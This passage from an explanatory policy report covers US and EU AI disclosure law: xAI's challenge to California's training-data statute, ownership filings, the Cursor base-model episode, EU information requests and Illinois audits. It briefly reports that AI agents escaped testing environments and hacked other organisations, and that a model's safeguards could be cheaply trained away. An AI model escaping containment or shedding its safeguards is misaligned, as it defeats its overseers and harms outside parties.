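The statement about other models' outputs is risky even with good records. The web now contains a lot of AI-generated text, so almost any recent crawl will include some. Northmere would be safer stating that it did not itself collect outputs from other companies' models, if that is true.

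An opponent could also allege that someone wrote an internal record after the dispute began. Northmere can reduce this risk by depositing the hashes with an outside timestamping service as it creates the files. The timestamp proves that a file existed on a certain date, though not that its contents were accurate.

### Trade secrets and xAI's challenge

Developers object to publishing any of this mainly because competitors will read it. The three frontier laws let a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York requires the company to describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it where possible, and to keep the full text for five years, as California does. EU authorities must keep the technical file confidential.

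AB 2013, the state law that requires disclosures about training data, has no clause allowing trade-secret redactions. The state laws that allow such redactions do so in reports that don't have to cover training data.

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. It has since become SpaceXAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the complaint called the statute a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

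The property claim relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which a trade secret can be property that the government may not take without paying. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, distinguishes two versions of the claim. The more aggressive version is that the law takes the secrets outright. Hattingh knows of no case in which such an argument has succeeded for trade secrets, and doubts that a general summary would reveal any secrets. For example, a company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing an original method of filtering.

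In the more conventional version, the court weighs the economic harm to xAI, the public purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected the information to stay secret. Hattingh thinks California has good arguments here too, because many other products carry disclosure duties and AI companies had little reason to assume they would never face them. But the law also covers systems released since 2022, and a company can't undo a past release the way it can choose not to release a new product in California.

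The outcome of the speech claim depends largely on how strictly the court reviews the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling reason and a closely tailored rule. California and its supporters want a much more lenient test. LawAI, a legal research institute, traces this test to the case *Zauderer*, which generally lets governments require disclosure of "purely factual and non-controversial information". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises its brief supporting California, argues that the law informs users and doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

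California's best answer on trade secrets is that the summaries are general, but the more general they are, the less they help consumers compare products. xAI argues both that the public has little use for the information and that even a partial list of sources could tip off rivals. Both claims can be true, because a competitor's engineer can learn more from a list of sources than most customers can. But the state's lawyers say xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish.

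Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims. However, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing". xAI's case was weak on evidence, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals".

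xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on 18 November. One judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law while the case continues, so developers must still comply.

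A ruling for xAI on property or vagueness grounds would mainly affect AB 2013. A broad ruling on speech could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Two of California's supporters, a lawyer and an advocacy group's spokesperson, told the publication that xAI was unlikely to win. Hattingh considers the frontier laws easier to defend because they concern catastrophic risks and exempt trade secrets.

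### How much developers disclose

Companies have interpreted AB 2013 as requiring only very general disclosures. Popular AI found that OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and sorts the data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator could learn from the disclosure that OpenAI used public material, but not whether it used a particular website. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups.

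The most systematic measurement is still the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 out of 100. It predates AB 2013 and most of the other state duties, so it can't show whether they have worked. Its scores measure whether a company disclosed something, so a company could score well with false statements. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, though a company selling mainly to other businesses may gain more from openness than a consumer chatbot company.

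Even a court may struggle to get a complete account. Meta, the defendant in a copyright case, identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period that it had used in training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer this "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge was expressing doubt, not finding that Meta had lied. If the list was incomplete, the cause could be concealment or poor records, and a good inventory would help to show which.

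### Federal proposals

Several federal proposals from 2026 would require wider disclosure. None had become law by the start of December.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs introduced in March, deals most directly with a model's origins. It would give the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, a year to write disclosure rules. According to Bill Sponsor's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), the rules would cover the sources of the training data, how the developer collected it, its size and composition, and the computing power used. Developers would publish some of this information on their websites and submit some only to the Commission.

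The bill would apply to models above 10^26 operations, models with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, and models that could pose significant risks to security or the public. It would therefore cover some popular models that took too little computing to fall under the state frontier laws. Companies could redact information for security reasons or to comply with federal law, but not just to protect trade secrets. If the Ninth Circuit accepted xAI's arguments, the lack of a trade secret exemption would invite a similar lawsuit.

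A developer that built on another covered company's model would have to link to that model's disclosures and document its own changes. The link is required only if that company has complied with the rules. The bill exempts "fully open-source" models without defining the term. If releasing a model's weights were enough to qualify, many of the models that companies most often build on would have no disclosures to link to.

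Two other House proposals are closer to the state frontier laws. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June, would require large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

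The FRONTIER Act followed in July, with three sponsors from each party. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration with a federal official. The framework's listed contents resemble California's and don't include training data or base models.

Two Democratic and two Republican senators announced a bill in September that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

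In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop their next models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The framework is a proposal, not a bill. Current rules cover only some of these uses. AB 2013 and the EU summary cover synthetic training data, but an AI agent can also write the training code, choose which experiments to run or decide which data to discard. The EU technical file might include such work under training methods, although Annex XI doesn't mention it. A developer could start preparing for such a duty by recording which model and version did each piece of work and which employee approved it.

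## Disclosing a developer's owners and the model it built on

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to tell the state who owns them. California's SB 53 does not, and none of the three laws expressly requires developers to disclose which base model they started from. The EU does require this, and officials in Washington are considering a narrower requirement for models from China.

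### New York's ownership filing

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless the developer has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law. A large frontier developer that trains a frontier model in New York therefore needs to file before training starts.

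Developers file with an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Spangler (2026) reported in Newsday that the governor had announced the office's first full-time hire only in September. The office may therefore have little capacity at first to check filings.

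The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
- its main owners
- the names and details of three contacts, the first of whom receives questions from the office and other government bodies

The office sets the form and can require further information, so it could try to add a question about the base model without waiting for a new statute.

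The ownership rule depends on whether the developer or its ultimate parent is private or publicly traded. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of the developer, or did within the past five years. The five-year period prevents investors from avoiding the list by selling just before the filing. A public company must list only current owners of 50 per cent or more.

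The public company's list will usually be empty. Someone with 30 per cent of the shares could dominate shareholder votes without appearing on it. However, federal securities rules already make most holders of more than 5 per cent of a listed American company's voting shares report their stakes publicly, so New York has less need to require disclosure. The private company's list is more informative, but an investor could hold $4.9 billion of a $100 billion developer, or 4.9 per cent, without appearing on it.

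The section doesn't specify which rule applies to a private developer with a publicly traded parent, which seems to fall under both. The look-back covers former owners of "such owner or its predecessors", where "such owner" probably means the developer but could be read as its current shareholders. The section also requires a list of owners but doesn't expressly require the size of each stake or each owner's country. Unless the office's form requires these details, a 5 per cent investor and an 80 per cent investor could look the same in the disclosure.

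A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. If an investor's stake in Northmere rose from 4 to 6 per cent, Northmere would have a new name to add and should refile. A sale of the Heron model to another company would also require a new statement, even if Northmere's shareholders stayed the same.

The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The section neither requires nor expressly forbids the office to publish the owners' names. A customer could therefore confirm that Northmere had filed without learning who owned it.

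If a developer fails to file or to correct false information, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing, on top of any other penalty and any unpaid costs. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to have to file.

### The Illinois filing

Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* uses the same ownership thresholds, five-year look-back, list of contacts and daily penalty. It also repeats the unclear reference to "the owner". Developers file with the state's emergency management agency, which publishes a list of those that have filed.

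Illinois differs mainly in requiring renewal every year. Its fees are normally non-refundable and cover each developer's share of the agency's estimated costs for the year plus any shortfall from earlier years. A developer can prepare one ownership file for both states, update it yearly, and send any material change to both at once.

Outsiders may have a better chance of seeing the owners' names in Illinois. An earlier text of the bill exempted incident reports, unredacted audits and several other records from the state's Freedom of Information Act, but not the disclosure statement. If the final law does the same, a journalist could request the statement, though general exemptions such as those for confidential business information might still apply.

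### Why an ownership list can be incomplete

Neither filing rule defines "beneficially own", nor does the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), which covers the whole New York law. Under federal securities rules, anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell shares beneficially owns them. Other definitions give more weight to who receives the profits. Two honest lawyers could therefore draw up different lists of owners for the same company, as these invented examples show.

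| Arrangement | What Northmere's share register shows | Who may belong on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Nominee | A founder holds 40 per cent | The foreign fund for which the founder holds it |
| Layered fund | A fund holds 12 per cent | The fund, the manager who votes its shares, and perhaps an investor who supplied 60 per cent of its money |
| Split stake | Three funds hold 4 per cent each | The manager who controls all three |
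| Convertible loan | The lender holds nothing | The lender, if its right to future shares counts |

A nominee is someone who holds shares in their own name for somebody else. The law is clearly meant to cover the person behind the nominee, but Northmere can name that person only if it knows about the arrangement. The founder might have signed a private agreement with the fund and never mentioned it. Neither filing rule requires shareholders to answer a developer's questions about whom they represent. Northmere should therefore write that duty into its shareholder agreement and ask each investor for a signed declaration before every filing.

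With a layered fund, the answer depends on whether ownership means money or control. The investor who supplied 60 per cent of the fund's money has an indirect economic share of 0.6 × 12, or 7.2 per cent of Northmere, above the threshold. But that investor may have no say in how the fund votes, while the manager may control all the votes with almost no money at stake. Listing only the fund might be technically defensible, but a regulator would learn little from a name such as "Growth Partners IV".

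An investor can easily keep each holding below 5 per cent by splitting a stake among several funds. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, however, a "person" can include a group of persons acting in concert, so a regulator could argue that three funds following one manager's instructions are a single owner of 12 per cent. The regulator would need evidence of coordination, since investors often vote the same way for their own reasons.

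Convertible investments raise a question of timing. Suppose that an investor lends Northmere $2 billion on terms that let it take new shares instead of repayment, at a price that values the existing company at $18 billion. On conversion it would own:

2 ÷ (18 + 2) = 10 per cent

The lender owns no shares in Northmere until its loan converts. Federal securities rules generally count shares that an investor has the right to acquire within 60 days, so they would count the lender's shares if it could convert the loan at will, but not if conversion depended on a funding round a year away. New York and Illinois have no equivalent rule. Northmere could avoid a dispute by listing the lender and explaining that its stake is conditional.

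Even an accurate list of a developer's owners would leave out those who influence it without owning any of it. A lender, for example, may have a veto over new debt, and a company that supplies most of the developer's computing power could put it out of business by ending the contract.

### What experience with ownership registers shows

Many countries already require companies to report their beneficial owners, and the results suggest what to expect from the AI filings. Since 2016, Britain has kept a public register of people who hold more than 25 per cent of a company's shares or votes or otherwise control it. For years the registrar, Companies House, had few powers to question what companies submitted, and the register accumulated obvious errors and implausible owners. Parliament strengthened those powers in 2023, and mandatory identity checks began in November 2025.

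An identity check establishes that the named person exists, but not that they really own the shares, and it won't reveal an owner the company left out. New York could make the same checks and still accept the Northmere founder as the owner of the 40 per cent stake. An official would need the side agreement, the record of who paid for the shares, or a witness to find the fund.

The British register's rules let a company demand information from people it believes to be its owners and restrict the shares of those who don't answer, a useful power that the state AI laws lack. But New York's 5 per cent threshold for private companies is much lower than Britain's, so an honest filing there reveals more investors.

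New York can't rely on a federal register to check an American developer's list. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created one, but it exempted many large companies from the start, and in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted all companies formed in the United States. The EU's registers cover companies there, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to them on privacy grounds. Journalists and others now generally need to show a legitimate interest to see them, so fewer people are in a position to notice an error.

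An ownership filing is still useful because it commits the developer to a dated list that an investigator can compare with other records. If Northmere named only its founders in January and an investigator later found the foreign fund in a bank record, Northmere would have to explain the difference. To prepare for that, it should keep the share register as it stood on the filing date, the investors' declarations, the fund and loan agreements, and a note of how it resolved doubtful cases.

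### How users found the model behind Composer 2

The best-known recent US dispute over an undisclosed base model involved Cursor, a tool that writes and edits computer code. Its developer, Anysphere, released the model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the launch materials presented it as a new Cursor model and did not name an outside base model.

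A developer named Fynn then intercepted requests from Cursor's software and found the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" normally stands for reinforcement learning, a form of further training. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Fynn's post received 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly did the same for Composer 2.

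An internal name does not prove a model's lineage, because a company could leave an old name on a new model. But within hours, before a technical test was needed, Cursor executive Lee Robinson confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi. In a post that Dataconomy reproduced, he said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model, and that this was why its test results were very different from Kimi's. Referring to the launch post, co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base."

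Robinson's figure makes Fynn's word "just" look unfair, since it means Cursor did three times as much training as the base model had received. But Composer 2 is still a derived model, and a buyer who wanted to avoid Chinese base models would have made the wrong choice based on the launch post. Outsiders can't check the figure without both companies' computing records.

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models. Cursor had failed to inform its customers, but there was no sign that it had taken the model without permission.

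Cursor later published a technical report that names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. Its next model, Composer 2.5, is also built on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The article gives the model's size as 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are used for each token.

### Whether the law required Cursor to name Kimi

No rule clearly required the name in the launch post. The EU's AI Act probably required it elsewhere, if Anysphere placed Composer 2 on the EU market and the model counted as general-purpose.

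If Robinson was right, the ratio of Cursor's own training to the original was far above the one-third at which the EU guidelines treat a modifier as a provider:

0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3

As the provider, Anysphere would have had to name Kimi K2.5 in its public summary of training content by the time it released Composer 2. Anysphere could argue that a model trained mainly for coding is too narrow to be general-purpose. That argument has some merit, but Composer 2 started from a general-purpose model and writes text as well as code.

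The American rules required less:

| Rule | In force in March 2026 | Did it require Cursor to name Kimi K2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably, in the public summary, if the model was general-purpose and on the EU market |
| California AB 2013 | Yes | Not expressly; it covers training data |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, and the model was probably too small to be covered |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | No | No; neither law expressly asks for the base model |

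If training Kimi accounted for a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2, it would have had to take 2.5 × 10^25 operations for Composer 2 to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Kimi uses 32 billion weights for each token, so this would have required about 130 trillion training tokens, more than eight times as many as the K2 Team used to pretrain its largest model.

The Kimi licence might also have required Cursor to name Kimi. It requires certain commercial products to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in their user interface, as cozypet pointed out in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, and Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2". But Robinson said that Cursor was complying with the licence through its partner, and Moonshot publicly supported the arrangement. The companies may have agreed on different terms. In any case, it is normally up to the owner to enforce a licence,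 so a licence gives customers little protection if the owner doesn't object to silence.

General consumer protection law can also forbid misleading omissions. Whether Cursor's omission was misleading enough to break such a law would depend on what it told its customers and whether the base model mattered to them.

### What the House committees found

The two House committees' joint report of 20 November 2026 used Composer 2 as one of three case studies, alongside Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash. The committees did not choose the three as a representative sample, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of them had broken a law in the parts of the report it reviewed.

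Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash reported 25 families of Chinese models in substantial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs per family.

Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, which is the committees' best evidence that use is hard to track. A company can download open weights and run them for years without an invoice, a contract or an account with the developer. The committees also say Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of business use, because engineers download many models only to try them and a single copy can serve millions of customers.

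Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Constantin (2026) reported in The Next Web that it had made no decision and set no timetable. SpaceX had completed its purchase of Anysphere in August, so a customer who checked only who owned Cursor would have found an American company and learned nothing about Moonshot.

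The report compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. As the House Homeland Security Committee recounts, another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that models are worse in one respect, because a renamed copy of a model is harder to find than a radio on a tower.

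DoorDash's answers support only part of the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. This suggests that removing Chinese models would usually be much cheaper than removing physical equipment, provided the company knows where it uses them. The difficulty of finding the models is a stronger argument for disclosure than the cost of replacing them.

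### Proposals to label Chinese models

The Trump administration's idea of requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models would address that problem directly, at least for companies that know which models they use. Three people told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the idea. It was unclear whether the administration would make it a formal rule.

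Any such rule would need to define "use". If it covered every experiment, DoorDash's disclosure might include models that its engineers had tested for an afternoon. A minimum cost, like DoorDash's $5,000, would shorten the list but could exclude a small model used for sensitive work. The rule would also have to cover derived models, or a company could avoid disclosure by training a Chinese model a little further and renaming it. It would also have to specify whether a business that only buys a product such as Cursor must disclose the product's underlying model. Few of Cursor's customers could have done so before Fynn's discovery.

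A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees recommend an inventory of AI components, which would be more useful to a company's security staff than a notice on a website because it could show which models and versions each system runs.

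Labels help security staff mainly by showing them what to look for. The committees cite independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company testing a coding tool would be unlikely to include such requests unless it knew that the tool was built on a Chinese model. When researchers find a fault in a model, only companies that know they use it, or something derived from it, can respond.

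Other risks have less to do with the country of origin. The committees report that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu refused roughly 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and that someone could cut that share to between 3 and 6 per cent for about $4,400. Anyone who downloads an American open-weight model can also try to train away its safeguards. The committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A label that mentioned only China would not distinguish Airbnb's arrangement from one that sent every conversation to a server in Beijing.

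Critics object that such labels would stigmatise products that are legal to use. Chinese industry experts told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the scrutiny of DoorDash was political and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but Reuters' account supports part of the objection. It says the disclosure plan would use a "name and shame" campaign to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions. If that is accurate, stigma is part of the purpose. A company might switch to a more expensive or less secure model to avoid the publicity, and companies that traced their models carefully would have more to disclose than those that never checked.

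A requirement to name every base model, whatever its country, would avoid most of this. The disclosure would include the model's exact version and developer, where the product runs it, and what further training it has had. Buyers worried about China could still act on that information, as could buyers worried about a fault in an American model. The EU's summary already requires the base model to be named regardless of country, though it covers providers rather than every business that uses AI. Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, supports disclosure and points out that some risks remain when American companies run Chinese models on their own computers. That argument equally supports a rule that covers all countries.

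### Origin rules for federal purchases

Federal purchasing rules have so far relied more on bans than on general disclosure requirements. The Department of Homeland Security's October order against DeepSeek covers civilian agencies. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 restricts the Defense Department's and its contractors' use of AI from DeepSeek and certain other Chinese developers. A ban on one company's technology doesn't automatically cover a model from another, such as Alibaba or Moonshot.

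The House committees want a wider ban on Chinese-developed models. It would cover federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and high-risk functions of critical infrastructure. Their recommendation implies that no such government-wide ban was in force in November 2026.

The rules on Huawei equipment are a precedent for how contractors might disclose a model's origin. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 requires a company seeking a federal contract to state whether it uses covered Chinese telecoms equipment, after making a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already has. No audit is required. Under the same standard, a contractor whose engineers had downloaded Qwen would have to disclose it. A contractor that bought Composer 2 on the day of its launch would probably not have had to disclose the base model, because only the supplier knew what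 it was. An effective rule would have to make suppliers tell the contractor the name of the base model, and require each company in the chain to keep a record of it.

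## Obtaining records that can confirm or contradict a disclosure

A company that gives false information in a public summary will probably repeat it in its other prepared documents. An official checking the information needs access to the model or records the company created while building it, such as training logs, invoices and engineers' messages. The European Commission can demand either from the provider of a general-purpose model. American officials rely mainly on subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. From 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors.

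### Requests for information in the EU

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the provider. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) calls these technical compliance dialogues the Office's first tool of choice. If dialogue is not sufficient, the Office may use the formal powers it gained on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies that haven't signed the voluntary code of practice can expect more formal requests than those that have.

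*Article 91* lets the European Commission ask for the documents the Act requires providers to keep and for any other information it needs to assess their compliance. It could therefore ask Northmere for the log showing which weights Heron's training began from, although the Act's list of required documents doesn't mention such a log. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for supplying incorrect information.

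The provider or its EU representative must reply. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving such an answer or failing to answer, even through negligence. If Northmere accidentally left Aldwick's model out of its public summary and then copied the summary into its reply without checking, the reply could be a second infringement.

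Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to set up procedures for answering requests and check that their documents are consistent. This check offers limited protection, because documents copied from one another contain the same mistakes. Northmere should answer from the original logs and admit when it can't find something.

The AI Office also needs to word its requests carefully. If it asked Northmere to "describe how you developed Heron", it might get a longer version of the press release. It would learn more from the first hour of the training log. Training software records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A model that starts from random numbers is about equally unsure among all the tokens it knows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its first recorded loss is therefore about:

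ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5

A model that starts from trained weights usually begins far lower, often around 2. If Heron's log began at 2, Northmere would have to produce the log of an earlier run of its own or name the model it started from. Northmere could forge a log, but the forgery would have to match its computing bills, saved snapshots and engineers' messages.

### The first requests

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. A Commission spokesman quoted in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

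In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen describes two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen didn't name the companies. On 1 September she wrote publicly that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

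Starting with missing summaries was sensible because they are easy to prove. But a company that published a complete but false summary on time was probably less likely to receive a copyright request.

Article 91 makes it compulsory to answer every request, including a "simple" one. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request before it fines a company for not answering the first. Article 101 doesn't mention a second request, and one would not help a company that had already given a wrong answer.

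By early December the Commission had announced no finding or fine from the August requests. Its best-known inquiry concerns safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent the requests after judging the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

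Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. A case about a false training summary would avoid that problem, because a provider must publish the summary when it places the model on the market.

### Evaluating a model and ordering changes

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's answers aren't enough to assess its compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

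*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't see which tests they run.

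The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider any contracts they had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent.

When the base model is disputed, access to the weights helps most, because it lets the evaluators compare Heron directly with the model they suspect it came from. They would learn less from access to the model about Northmere's contracts and data purchases, so the Commission would still have to obtain those records under Article 91.

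Christoph explains that Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman mentioned recall as a possibility "in extreme cases". If all Northmere had done was leave its base model out of the summary, an order to correct the summary would be more proportionate than a recall. A recall would also do little about open weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

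The Commission can use all these powers before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. It generally has five years from the infringement to impose one, but each request for information restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years in total. If Northmere gives a false answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until 1 March 2032 to fine it. A further request in February 2032 would extend that deadline to February 2037, and more requests could extend it to 1 March 2037 at the latest. Court proceedings over a Commission decision can extend this limit. If an infringement continues, as a false summary left online arguably does, the period begins only when the infringement ends. Northmere should therefore keep the underlying records for at least ten years after the model leaves the market.

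### Separate powers over AI systems

An AI system is a product, such as a chatbot, that uses a model. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave the Commission new powers over some AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes these as systems whose developer also made the underlying model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

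The new powers go further in some respects, as the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* shows.

| | General-purpose models | Certain AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Main articles of the AI Act | 91 to 93 and 101 | 75a to 75d |
| Requests for information | The provider must answer | A company may ignore a "simple request", but any answer must be correct; a request by formal decision is binding |
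| Inspecting offices | No express power | Yes, if they are in the EU |
| Questioning staff on the spot | No express power | Yes, during an inspection |
| Ordering a company to keep records | No express power | Yes |
| Detailed procedural rules | In force since 10 August 2026 | Draft published on 12 October 2026 |

The draft covers access to the Commission's file, the protection of business secrets and the time limits for fines. The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

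Many developers sell both a model and a chatbot built on it, so both sets of powers apply to them. If Northmere ran a Heron chatbot from an office in Dublin, officials investigating the chatbot could enter the office and copy its records. They could not simply use the inspection to search for evidence about Heron's training data, because they must tell the company the subject of the investigation. But information collected under Article 75a may be used for the purposes of the whole AI Act. If an email relevant to the chatbot investigation also discussed the base model, it might therefore lead to a request about the model under Article 91.

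### Audits in Illinois

The yearly Illinois audit will cover a large frontier developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors.

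Levi and colleagues write that the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The report must explain whether the developer has substantially complied, describe each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

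Neither law firm's summary mentions an auditor's right to see particular records. A developer and its auditor should therefore settle access in their contract, including whether the auditor can read raw training logs and interview engineers without a manager present. If the auditor sees only documents that the compliance department has selected, the audit will mostly test whether those documents are consistent with each other.

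An audit would reach some false statements of origin but not others:

| Northmere's false statement | Would an Illinois audit be likely to cover it? |
|---|---|
| Its ownership filing omits the foreign fund. | Yes, because the Act requires the filing. |
| Its summary of risk assessments says it removed papers on biological weapons from the training data. | Probably, because the Act requires the summary. |
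| Its model card says it trained Heron only on licensed books. | Probably not, because the Act doesn't require information on training data. |
| Its launch post says it trained Heron from scratch. | Probably not, unless the base model affects a required risk assessment. |
| It says that none of its models took more than 10^26 operations to train. | No, because it would claim to be outside the Act and hire no auditor. |

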